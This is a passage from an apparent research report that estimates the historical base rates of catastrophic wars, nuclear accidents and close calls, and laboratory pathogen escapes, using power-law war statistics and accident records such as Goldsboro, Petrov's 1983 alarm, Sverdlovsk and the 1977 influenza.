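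The Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, a companion to the Correlates of War list, goes back to 1816 and records threats, displays and uses of force between states, including many that killed nobody. It is useful for studying how often states confront each other, but it can't show how many people a very large war would kill.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) has figures from 1946 onward and the lowest threshold for including a conflict, 25 battle-related deaths in a year. It classifies a conflict as a war if there are at least 1,000 such deaths in a calendar year. It also counts fighting between non-state groups and deliberate attacks on civilians, but not deaths from hunger or disease. For 2025, *UCDP* (2026) recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since the series began. Thirteen were wars, up from 11 in 2024. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023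 to eight in 2025, also a record, and included fighting between India and Pakistan. Organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, making it the second-deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

The war between Russia and Ukraine accounted for at least 94,700 of those deaths, about 62% of the worldwide battle-related total. At that rate, the war would take more than a century to kill 10 million people. Recent conflict counts are therefore evidence about how often states fight, but they include no event close to that scale.

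### Richardson's law

Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist, made the first serious attempt to find a pattern in the sizes of wars. He found that war sizes have a heavy tail, meaning that rare, enormous wars account for much of the total harm. On the Correlates of War list, the median war killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16,634,907, about 2,100 times as many.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines an America where human heights have such a tail but still average 1.7 meters. One person would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimeters tall. Someone measuring people at random could go a long time without meeting a giant, and would be wrong to conclude that giants no longer existed.

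Richardson described the sizes of wars with a power law, in which multiplying the death toll by a given number always divides the frequency by the same factor. Above some minimum size, the share of wars that kill at least *x* people is

(x ÷ minimum)^−(α − 1)

where α sets how quickly large wars become rare. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Richardson also argued that new wars begin at random, with the same probability every year. Together the two claims make a stationary model of war.

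Clauset, a computer scientist, tested both claims with modern methods and could reject neither. The power law fits the 51 wars (out of 95) with at least 7,061 battle deaths, and the best estimate of α is 1.53. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. These figures are enough to estimate the chance of another war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War:

Share of wars in the tail: 51 ÷ 95 = 0.54

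Share of those at least as large as the Second World War: (16,634,907 ÷ 7,061)^−0.53 = 0.016

Chance per war: 0.54 × 0.016 = 0.0088

Wars per century: 100 ÷ 1.91 = 52

Chance of at least one in a century: 1 − (1 − 0.0088)^52 = 37%

Clauset's own figure is 43%, or about one such war every 161 years. He refitted the model to many resampled versions of the data and averaged the results. Averaging gives a higher figure partly because heavier-tailed fits raise the estimate more than lighter-tailed fits lower it.

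A catastrophe as defined here requires far fewer battle deaths, because civilian deaths count too. The Second World War killed about 73 million people, or 4.4 for every battle death. If other large wars had the same ratio, 2.3 million battle deaths would mean 10 million deaths in total, and the fitted power law gives a war of that size a 1.3% chance each year. Counting the two World Wars over the 181 years of data gives 1.1%. The power law therefore adds little to the count at this threshold, but it matters more for wars larger than any in the record.

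### Has the risk fallen since 1945?

These estimates treat the 19th century, the World Wars and the present as products of one unchanging process. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the period after 1945 the "Long Peace" because the superpowers had avoided fighting each other. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker described it as part of a much longer decline in all kinds of violence. He accepts that the sizes of wars have a heavy tail, and considers a war with 100 million deaths extremely unlikely but not astronomically so. The dispute is over whether the peace since 1945 is evidence of a safer world or just luck.

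Clauset tested this by simulation. He kept the starting year of each of the 95 wars and gave each a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. In the real record, 19 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years, and only five between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. In the simulations, the chance that a war would be large never changed, yet 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. 11% contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

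A direct comparison of the two periods makes the peace look more unusual. At the earlier rate, about ten large wars should have begun between 1940 and 2003, and the chance of five or fewer is about 5%, or about 10% after allowing for uncertainty in the earlier rate. But people chose 1940 as the dividing line after seeing where the violence stopped, which exaggerates the contrast's significance. Clauset's test avoids this problem by counting quiet stretches anywhere in the simulated history, but as a result it can detect only very large changes. If the postwar pattern continued, it would take about 100 years from 2003 to become statistically distinguishable from luck, and only a few decades less if there were no large wars at all after 2003. Clauset concludes that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic, but this test would not yet have detected a halving in the rate of large wars.

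In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the statisticians Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed at least 3,000 people, including civilians. Those that killed at least 10 million came 133 years apart on average, which implies an annual probability of about 0.75%. When they scaled each death toll to the present world population, the average gap between conflicts of that size fell to 52 years, which implies 1.9% a year. The older death tolls are very uncertain. Estimates for China's An Lushan rebellion of 755 run from 8 million to 36 million, and Cirillo and Taleb think their middle figure of 13 million could be ten times too high. Scaled to the world population of 2015, that middle figure becomes about 390 million.

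With an average gap of 133 years, the chance of going 81 years without such a war is 54%, so the absence of one since 1945 is unremarkable. Rejecting that rate at the usual 5% level would take about 400 years without one. Cirillo and Taleb therefore write, fairly, that the data are neither for nor against a structural change. Their later essay, *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, calls the long-peace thesis "statistically invalid," but the thesis can't be refuted by a test that needs 400 years of peace to detect a change.

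The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made another version of the skeptical case in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to Spagat and colleagues, he fitted one power law to wars up to the Second World War and another to later ones, and could not reject the hypothesis that their slopes (α) were the same. A rough calculation with Clauset's data shows that this kind of test can miss a large change. Suppose 30 of the 51 wars in the tail came before the break and 21 after. If α had risen from 1.53 to 1.83, a war in the tail would be a tenth as likely to reach the size of the Second World War, but the test would miss the change at least half the time.

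### The case for a decline

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) looked for a break without fixing its date in advance. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, they modeled the sizes of all 95 wars, not just the largest, which gave them more data. They found that the distribution probably changed, most likely in 1950. Nygård told Science Norway that wars after the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as those before it. The date is less certain than the change, since the same team had earlier favored 1965. Clauset still considers the data too thin to support the conclusion, according to the University of Oslo's magazine Apollon.

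Fagan and colleagues allowed for several breaks and found them around 1910 and 1950, with possible others in the 1830s and 1994. They first tested their methods on simulated wars. With 600 wars and one large change in the middle, the best method typically placed the break within about 15 wars of the correct point. One of the two methods they relied on also tended to report many breaks when there were none, so they trusted most the breaks that both detected. The breaks around 1910 and 1950 are evidence that the era of the World Wars was unusually violent, but weaker evidence that the present is safer than the 19th century.

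Spagat and colleagues make that second comparison with Project Mars, which includes the colonial wars missing from the older list. They calculated how many wars would have begun between 1951 and 2011 if the 1800 to 1950 rate had continued. The first two rows below follow their calculation, and the last applies the same method to their count of the largest wars.

| Soldiers killed in action | Expected wars, 1951–2011 | Actual wars |
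|---|---|---|
| Any number in the dataset | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 (the median) | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 | 4 | 4 |

When wars of all sizes are counted together, the slowdown is very unlikely to be luck. If the rate at which wars begin had not changed, the probability of a slowdown that large would be below 0.0001. For wars above the median size, the probability is a little over 3%. Wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers began almost exactly as often as before.

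That last row is weak evidence that nothing changed, because there are so few cases. With four wars expected, only seeing none would have counted as a significant decline. If the true rate had halved, the chance of seeing none would have been 13%. Spagat and colleagues make the same point about their own tests, which had less than an even chance of detecting a 30% slowdown around the median size.

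The evidence for decline becomes stronger when researchers divide deaths by world population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020), by Stijn van Weezel, does this and finds some evidence that the risk of dying in battle fell from 1947 onward. Deaths relative to population are a sensible measure of the danger to a randomly chosen person. But Clauset objects that population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it produces a decline almost automatically, and that nobody expects a war in Yemen to become deadlier because Canada's population has doubled. The absolute number of deaths is the right measure for estimating the chance of 10 million deaths.

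Better military medicine also complicates the count. More wounded soldiers now survive, so battle deaths can fall even when the fighting is just as intense, and some wars no longer reach the threshold for inclusion. Spagat and colleagues regard this as part of the explanation for the decline rather than a reason to doubt it. Better medicine offers little reassurance about the risk of nuclear war, because hospitals would be destroyed too.

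The two sides' estimates differ by about a factor of three. Suppose Nygård is right, and that every war is now a quarter of its former size. Because the tail is so heavy, the chance that a given war matches the Second World War would fall only by about half, and the 37% chance per century would fall to 20%. If wars also begin only 60% as often, as in Project Mars, it would fall to about 12%, or 0.13% a year. This disagreement is modest compared with the uncertainty about whether any of these data apply to a war with nuclear weapons.

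### From past wars to a nuclear or AI-age war

The largest war in the record killed about 73 million people. To estimate the chance of a deadlier one, researchers have to extend the curve beyond its last data point. The table gives estimates based on Clauset's figures, for three values of α that all fit the data reasonably well (1.53 and one standard error either side).

| Battle deaths, at least | Chance per century, α = 1.46 | α = 1.53 | α = 1.60 |
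|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6 million | 55% | 37% | 23% |
| 100 million | 29% | 16% | 9% |
| 1 billion | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 8 billion | 4.5% | 1.7% | 0.7% |

The last row is impossible in practice, since nearly everyone alive would have to die in battle. The curve doesn't account for this limit, and assigns some probability even to wars that kill more people than exist. The uncertainty also grows with the size of the war. The estimates in the outer columns differ by a factor of a little over two in the first row and almost seven in the last.

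Extending a curve in this way can work over short distances. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) took a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed those of September 11, 2001, which had killed nearly six times as many people as the next-largest event. From the remaining attacks, they estimated that the chance of at least one attack that size over the period was between 11% and 35%. The smaller attacks were therefore evidence that a much larger one was plausible. But Clauset and Woodard could not tell from the data which of several tail shapes was correct, and they caution that a poor choice can badly distort the estimate. Estimating the chance of a war with a billion battle deaths requires a far longer extrapolation, because such a war would be 60 times the size of the largest on record.

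Cirillo and Taleb rule out death tolls larger than the world population by setting a ceiling, *H*, equal to that population (7.2 billion when they wrote). They stretch the scale of deaths so that the ceiling moves to infinity, fit a heavy-tailed curve on the stretched scale, and convert the results back. A death toll of 10 million hardly changes on the stretched scale, but a toll of 3.6 billion, half of humanity, becomes about 5 billion, and a toll of 99% of humanity becomes about 33 billion. The method gives a finite average death toll, about twice the simple average of the recorded conflicts they used.

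The ceiling is real, but how the risk falls off near it is an assumption. According to Cirillo and Taleb, no conflict has killed more than 19% of humanity, the share they assign to China's Three Kingdoms period. Fagan and colleagues found that applying the ceiling usually made little difference to their results, probably because no war in their data came near it. The historical record therefore can't show whether a war that had killed half the world's population would be likely to stop there.

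Research on how wars grow gives some reason to take the risk of very large wars seriously. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) examined yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008 in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. They found that large wars became large because the fighting escalated, and were seldom unusually long or unusually intense at the start. In each additional year of war, the annual death toll had about a 10% chance of doubling and a 1% chance of rising at least tenfold. Very large civil wars tended to become less intense, but large wars between states showed no such tendency.

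The data included only 22 wars between states, however, so the researchers used the escalation pattern of civil wars. To match the historical sizes of interstate wars, they multiplied the first year's deaths by 20 and, in the version that fitted best, let the fighting escalate twice in each period. That makes escalation a plausible explanation for Richardson's curve, but the model's steps are a year long, and a nuclear exchange could be over in hours. Its size would depend on how many weapons were launched and where they fell, not on how many soldiers each side could recruit the following year.

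None of these datasets contains a war between major nuclear powers. Nuclear weapons may have made war between great powers rarer but far deadlier, and a curve fitted to two centuries of mostly non-nuclear wars cannot separate the two effects. If such wars were now a tenth as frequent, but each was 20 times as likely to kill a billion people, the risk of a billion deaths would have doubled. Even with that higher risk, there would most likely have been no war between the great powers on the scale of the World Wars since 1945, and there has been none.

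There is even less evidence about wars shaped by advanced AI. Clauset's data end in 2003 and Project Mars in 2011, before any army could have used the current generation of AI systems. The Uppsala figures run through 2025, but they sort deaths by who was fighting and who was killed, so they can't show whether a decision made with the help of AI made a war larger or smaller.

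## Nuclear accidents, false alarms and crises that stopped short

There is no record of a war between major nuclear powers, but there are records of many incidents that could have started one. Bombers have dropped hydrogen bombs by mistake, warning systems have given false alarms of attack, and leaders have threatened nuclear war in crises they later settled. An incident is a close call if it could have led to a catastrophe or a nuclear detonation but did not. Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. The coin has landed tails every year so far, but in some years it teetered on its edge first.

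Engineers learn from partial failures of this kind. Before its 2000 crash, Concorde had tire failures 10 to 100 times as often as slower airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tire failures punctured a fuel tank. The first two steps of the accident had therefore happened several times before. The early steps toward nuclear war have happened too, but people disagree about which incidents to count, and nobody has data on the last steps.

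### What the lists count

In 1981 the US Defense Department published summaries of 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. The department calls these accidents Broken Arrows. Atomic Archive's *Broken Arrows* defines the term as an unexpected event that ends in the accidental launch, firing, detonation, theft or loss of a weapon. In 1957 a bomb fell 1,700 feet from a B-36 bomber in New Mexico, and its conventional explosives threw fragments up to a mile. In 1958, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a B-47 dropped a bomb on a family's garden in South Carolina, leaving a crater at least 50 feet wide. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion.

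One accident came much closer, in 1961, when two hydrogen bombs fell near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of the four safety mechanisms in one of them failed. According to the William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents*, a single low-voltage switch prevented the detonation. An explosion there would have been a disaster, but it would probably have killed 10 million people only if it had set off a war, for instance if Washington had mistaken it for an attack. The Pentagon's list is therefore mainly evidence about how safely the United States handled its bombs.

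The Pentagon's official list includes only the worst accidents. *Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings* explains that the Pentagon files some similar events under other names, such as "Bent Spear" and "Empty Quiver." In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), the journalist points out that many near misses never reach the official list. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Schlosser asked the government for its accident records and received a 245-page document that covered only ten years. *The nature of Pu-bearing particles from the Maralinga nuclear testing site, Australia* gives a total of more than 230 recorded weapon accidents between 1950 and 1988.

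The record of false alarms is separate and much longer. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reports 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984, or 144 a year. The figure comes from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning organization, and it depends on how serious an alert must be to count as a false alarm. NORAD's officers reviewed about 20,800 alerts in those eight years and had to evaluate 1,152 of them as possible threats. Only a handful led to the next stage, a conference of senior commanders. None led to the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

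The best-known false alarms had ordinary causes. In October 1960 the warning system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had picked up its own echo from the Moon. In November 1979 an operator mistakenly fed a tape simulating an attack into NORAD's computers. In 1980 a faulty microchip set off repeated alerts, some serious enough to wake senior officials, according to Dagens' *The moments when nuclear war came down to a single decision*.

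Other researchers have looked for cases in which a government or its forces came close to using nuclear weapons. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by Benoît Pelopidas and three colleagues for the London research institute Chatham House, describes 13 such cases, from Cuba in 1962 to the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001 and 2002. This approach includes crises and false alarms but omits bombs that fell by accident, and the researchers have to judge what counts as coming close.

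That judgment is especially hard for crises. In September 1961 a television reporter asked Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, whether he would use nuclear weapons over Berlin, and McNamara said he definitely would (Leitenberg 1995). Bunn (2026), in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, counts Berlin among the times the world moved toward nuclear war, partly because officials briefed President Kennedy on a nuclear first strike. Someone else could call both the threat and the briefing ordinary deterrence.

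The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which published its assessment in 2026, counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to the news site Common Dreams. The passage Common Dreams quotes gives no source for the tally and defines neither category. The Pentagon admits to 32 accidents with American weapons alone over a period half as long, so the commission must have used a narrower definition of an accident or an incomplete list.

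Agreement between such lists is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share their sources. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* finds that nuclear weapons have come close to use more than a dozen times since 1945. Its timeline relies largely on a list in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and Ord relied mostly on the Pentagon's 1981 document. The Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Close Calls* covers only events that the United States has declassified and is, by its own account, probably very incomplete. The political scientist Andrew Bennett notes that the people involved also have reasons to underreport close calls, and occasionally to exaggerate them.

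Definitions even affect whether close calls seem to have stopped. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper, lists incidents between 1950 and 1995 but none in the next 25 years that met its criteria. But Chatham House's list includes two crises between India and Pakistan in those 25 years.

### Cuba, 1962

Kennedy and Bundy took part in the same deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, but their estimates of the risk of war differed by a factor of at least 33. Kennedy put the odds between one in three and even. Bundy, in a 1988 book, put them at one in a hundred, citing Kennedy's and Khrushchev's prudence and their control over their own forces.

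Later disclosures cast doubt on the second part. Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion, but this became public only in 1992. The story that Arkhipov talked the captain of the submarine B-59 out of using a nuclear torpedo followed in 2002. Kennedy did not know about either danger when he made his own, much higher estimate.

Hellman thinks that, if the reports are correct, around 25% would be a reasonable figure for the chance that B-59 would use its torpedo, because one of the two officers in the dispute wanted to. This is a guess based on two people, but if it is even roughly right, Bundy's figure of 1% for the total risk of war is hard to defend. It would require that a nuclear attack on American warships had less than a 4% chance of leading to war.

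The decision not to invade can also be interpreted in two ways. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favored air strikes followed by an invasion, and the Joint Chiefs recommended both. Someone drafted a speech for Kennedy announcing that the strikes had taken place. McNamara later said that the invading troops would almost surely have met nuclear fire, forcing the United States to reply in kind. Kennedy had a week to reconsider because he persuaded newspapers to hold the story. One could say that the world was lucky the story didn't leak, or that the leaders, given time to think, rejected the plan most likely to start a nuclear war.

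### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

According to *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he later said the alert hadn't felt right. Investigators traced the false alarm to sunlight reflecting off clouds.

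People disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015), the physicist Max Tegmark suggests that without people like Petrov and Arkhipov there might already have been a global nuclear war. He adds that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the proper protocol. Russia's mission to the United Nations had taken the opposite view in 2006, saying that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could launch on the evidence of a single system, and that other sources, such as ground-based radar, would have had to confirm the attack. Since there was no attack, the radars would have found nothing.

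Governments have an interest in describing their own command systems as safe. A rule requiring confirmation also doesn't show how frightened leaders would have behaved with only minutes to decide, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. Still, the Russian argument includes a step that the popular story leaves out, the leadership's decision whether to launch. The risk that night was the chance that the duty officer would report an attack, multiplied by the chance that the leadership would then launch before anyone corrected the mistake. Suppose half of all officers in Petrov's position would have reported an attack. The risk would have been 5% if the leadership then had a one-in-ten chance of launching, and 0.05% if that chance was one in a thousand.

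### India and Pakistan, 2022 and 2025

On March 9, 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile, which had no warhead, flew about 124 kilometers into the country and crashed near the town of Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile inside Pakistani airspace for less than four minutes. India took two days to acknowledge the launch, blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance and later dismissed three air force officers. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate.

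The two countries were not in a military crisis at the time, but in May 2025 they fought after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Bunn describes the clash as the first between nuclear-armed states to involve large-scale aerial combat and missile and drone strikes, and says the strikes were the deepest there in 50 years. On the last day of fighting, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defense minister then denied that one was scheduled. This may have been a nuclear threat or just confusion. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

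The fighting is evidence that nuclear-armed states can strike deep into each other's territory and still stop, and that nuclear weapons do not prevent such strikes. An accident like the one in 2022 would have been much more dangerous during the fighting.

### The arithmetic of close calls

A list of close calls can be turned into an annual risk with one multiplication:

annual risk = close calls per year × chance that a close call ends in catastrophe

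The Lancet Commission counts 21 close calls in 63 years, an average of one every three years. Nobody has measured the second factor, the probability that a close call leads to catastrophe. The table uses three assumed values for it and treats all the close calls as equally dangerous.

| Chance that a close call goes wrong | Annual risk | Chance of surviving all 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3% | 11% |
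| 1 in 100 | 0.33% | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.033% | 98% |

Survival is evidence against only the highest of these figures. Surviving all 21 close calls is about nine times as likely if each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong as if each had a 1-in-10 chance, but only 1.2 times as likely as if each had a 1-in-100 chance. The record is therefore very weak evidence for 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100.

Counting close calls does not lower the upper bound on the annual risk of catastrophe. Close calls add information only if someone can judge how close each one came. By the rule of three, 21 close calls without a catastrophe limit the chance of catastrophe per close call to 3/21, or about 14%. Multiplying by the rate of 21 close calls in 63 years gives 3/63, or 4.8% a year. The 21 cancels out, so 63 years without a catastrophe would give the same bound on their own. Similarly, NORAD's 1,152 false alarms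 limit the chance of war per alarm to about 0.26%, but at 144 alarms a year this allows an annual risk of 37.5%, the same bound the rule gives for eight years without a war.

Those judgments can change the answer greatly. Suppose that 20 of the 21 close calls each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and that the other was the Cuban crisis. With Kennedy's lower figure for Cuba, one in three, the average risk over the period comes to 0.56% a year. With Bundy's it is 0.05%. The disagreement about one crisis changes the estimate almost twelvefold, before anyone argues about the other 20. (Both men's odds were for war, which might have killed fewer than 10 million people.)

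Industrial safety research is another source for the conditional probability. Studies of different industries have found from 50 to 3,000 near misses for every accident. Applied to one nuclear close call every three years, those ratios give an annual risk between 0.011% and 0.67%. But these industries have enough accidents to calculate a ratio, and their near misses include minor slips that would be left out of any list of nuclear close calls.

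If there had been 189 unknown incidents as dangerous as the known ones, making 210 close calls in all, each with a 1-in-100 chance of going wrong, the annual risk would have been 3.3% and the chance of surviving them all only 12%. If the unknown incidents were mostly harmless, the estimated risk would barely change.

### Luck or safeguards

Pelopidas concludes from declassified documents, testimonies and interviews that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" to avoid nuclear war. He rejects the common belief that fear of retaliation and shared habits of restraint have prevented it. Hellman also thinks the world would need extreme luck to survive more than a few crises like the Cuban missile crisis. The chance of getting through three such crises would be 30% at the lower of Kennedy's odds of war and 97% at Bundy's.

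The political scientist Scott Sagan explained in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) how safeguards can create danger. Around midnight on October 25, 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. That alarm triggered others across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a faulty alarm system instead sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills, so they believed that a nuclear war was starting. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights.

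In *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), the French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais argues, by contrast, that no incident since the Second World War came close to causing a nuclear war. He credits prudent leaders and effective safety mechanisms. The same incidents provide some support for this. In 1979, officers checked the false warning against radar and satellite data and found no attack. After the Volk Field incident, the Air Force changed its alarm system to prevent a repeat. Even at Goldsboro the last safety mechanism held, although the failure of the other three suggests that a crash can disable several at once.

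Some writers accept part of both arguments. In a fact sheet accompanying its report *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that safety measures have probably kept the chance of a mistaken launch small, but that each further close call adds to the danger. Simon Beard, who studies the risk of human extinction, thinks that nuclear arsenals regularly produce near misses and that most end safely because "cool heads tend to prevail." Beard still considers the risk too high because there are so many near misses. The disagreement is therefore largely about how likely a close call is to end in catastrophe. We must have been lucky so far if that probability is one in ten, but not necessarily if it is one in a thousand.

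To tell whether luck or safeguards mattered more, researchers would need to know what stopped each incident and how many other checks remained. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* finds that several incidents ended safely only because someone departed from established protocol, which suggests luck. But lists of close calls are a biased sample because they leave out alarms that the first check caught. NORAD's counts include those alarms and are evidence for safeguards. Officers dismissed roughly 19 out of 20 alerts without having to evaluate them as possible threats, and none of the rest reached the president's conference.

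Realistic drills could help show how people respond to false alarms. The outcome at that step was lucky if only ten out of 100 trained officers in Petrov's position would have called the alarm false, but not if 99 would have. War games could provide similar evidence about how leaders behave, and Hellman wants the United States to declassify more of their results. In 2018 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, described a game that ended in global nuclear war, but nobody can calculate how often that happens without knowing how many games ended differently. Players also know that they are in a game, so they may not act as they would in a real crisis.

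Drills in calm periods could still miss the greatest danger, which is that safeguards may fail together in a crisis. Bunn, drawing on Sagan, notes that accidents are more likely in a major crisis and more likely to escalate. Suppose two independent checks each miss one false alarm in 100, so that one in 10,000 gets past both. If the stress of a crisis makes each check miss one in ten, one in 100 will get past both. Crises that took up just 1% of the time would then account for about half of the alarms that got through, even if alarms were no more frequent than usual. NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1984 can't show whether this happens, because there was no crisis on the scale of Cuba in those years.

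The Pentagon has reported no Broken Arrow since 1980. The military may have learned from its mistakes, but American bombers also stopped flying routine patrols with nuclear weapons in 1968, so there have been far fewer opportunities for the kind of accident that makes up most of the list. The improvement is good evidence that American bombs are less likely to fall or explode by accident, but not that India and Pakistan would correctly identify a stray missile during a war.

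## Weapons programmes, laboratory escapes and failures of prevention

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, but dangerous pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times, and one escape probably caused a pandemic. Researchers who study biological risk can therefore count real accidents as well as close calls. Some governments built biological weapons or ran the laboratories that leaked, and every government is responsible for stopping outbreaks, whatever their source.

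### Weapons programs

According to *Anthrax revisited*, at least eight countries had, or probably had, offensive biological weapons programmes that included anthrax. The United States ended its programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states even to develop such weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept the largest programme in the world.

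Outsiders find it hard to tell a weapons programme from legitimate research. Soviet scientists made their anthrax vaccine strains resistant to antibiotics so that doctors could give patients the vaccine and antibiotics at the same time. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* suggests that they may have developed antibiotic-resistant anthrax for weapons as well.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists the attacks and accidents that became public after the convention took effect. Few were deliberate attacks by states. The largest was in Rhodesia, where anthrax infected thousands of people and killed at least 82 during the insurgency of the late 1970s. Some researchers dispute the cause, but recent studies of where the cases occurred strongly suggest the outbreak was not natural. In 2001, letters containing anthrax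 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist in the government's biodefense program.

Weapons programmes also infect their own staff. A later review of the American programme's medical records found 423 infections between 1943 and 1969. That is about six times the number of events Manheim and Lewis list for the whole world over the next four decades. However, the American figure counts people rather than incidents, and it includes years before modern safety equipment was routine. The Army disclosed the programme's deaths only under pressure from Congress. Manheim and Lewis think it nearly certain that other countries' programmes had accidents that remain secret.

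### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In early April 1979, workers at a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and nobody replaced it. The plant was processing anthrax for missiles. Its machines ran for several hours and blew spores over a ceramics factory and the surrounding area. Most of the people who fell ill lived or worked within 4 kilometers of the plant, but animals caught anthrax up to 60 kilometers away, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

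Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses estimated about 105 deaths, and one article gave a figure as high as a thousand. Nobody can settle the number because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

The authorities blamed contaminated meat from illegal market stalls. They altered medical records, gave families false accounts of the deaths and refused to let independent scientists investigate. But autopsies showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, which is rare in natural anthrax and does not result from eating bad meat. Soviet medical experts shared some information with the United States after nine years, and Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the accident after 13, in 1992. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues recovered the bacterium's genome from victims' tissue that had outlasted the cover-up, as reported in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome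 Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (2016).

Manheim and Lewis call Sverdlovsk the only well-documented accident in an illegal state weapons program since 1975. In 1990, a count of officially confirmed accidents of this kind would have come to zero. If a government today could hide an accident for as long as Sverdlovsk was hidden, an equally serious one since 2013 could still be missing from the record.

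Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so a leak of this kind could hardly kill 10 million people. Smallpox does, and Manheim and Lewis describe an earlier Soviet accident with it. In 1971 a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea infected someone on a nearby ship, which carried the virus to a port city. The authorities quarantined thousands of people, stopped all traffic in and out of the city and vaccinated more than 50,000.

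### The influenza of 1977

H1N1 influenza disappeared in 1957, when another strain replaced it. In May 1977 it reappeared in northeast China and soon spread to the Soviet Union and then worldwide. It infected mainly people too young to have been exposed to it before. Influenza viruses mutate constantly, and 27 years of circulation would have changed this one much more, but it was genetically very close to a sample from 1950. *The Re-Emergence of H1N1 Influenza Virus in 1977* explains that scientists therefore generally assume the virus had spent most of those years in a laboratory freezer.

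How the virus got out is less clear. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives a laboratory accident or a live-vaccine trial as the most likely origin. Many samples were sensitive to temperature, a trait that scientists select for when they weaken a virus to make a live vaccine. Other samples were not, so the virus may have escaped partway through that process. Scientists also had a reason to work on such a vaccine, because an H1N1 outbreak at Fort Dix, New Jersey, had alarmed health officials in 1976. That April, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting urged extreme caution with live H1N1 vaccines, which they feared might spread, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*.

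Manheim and Lewis also consider a deliberate release or an accident in weapons research possible, although a mild influenza would have been an odd choice of weapon. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied any laboratory escape. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* accepts a leak as one possibility among several, but argues that the laboratory responsible would have noticed and admitted it by now. The Sverdlovsk cover-up gives reason to doubt this, and the laboratory may never have known about a leak. The same paper notes that one of the virus's genes resembled a 1947 strain, so the virus was a mixture that could have formed in nature, but a natural mixture would still have kept mutating over the next 27 years.

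If the 1977 virus came from a Chinese or Soviet laboratory or vaccine trial, a state caused a pandemic, though nobody knows which state. The virus infected millions of people, but no credible estimate of the deaths comes close to 10 million. In a base rate, the 1977 pandemic therefore probably counts as one pandemic of laboratory origin but not as a catastrophe.

### What the accident records contain

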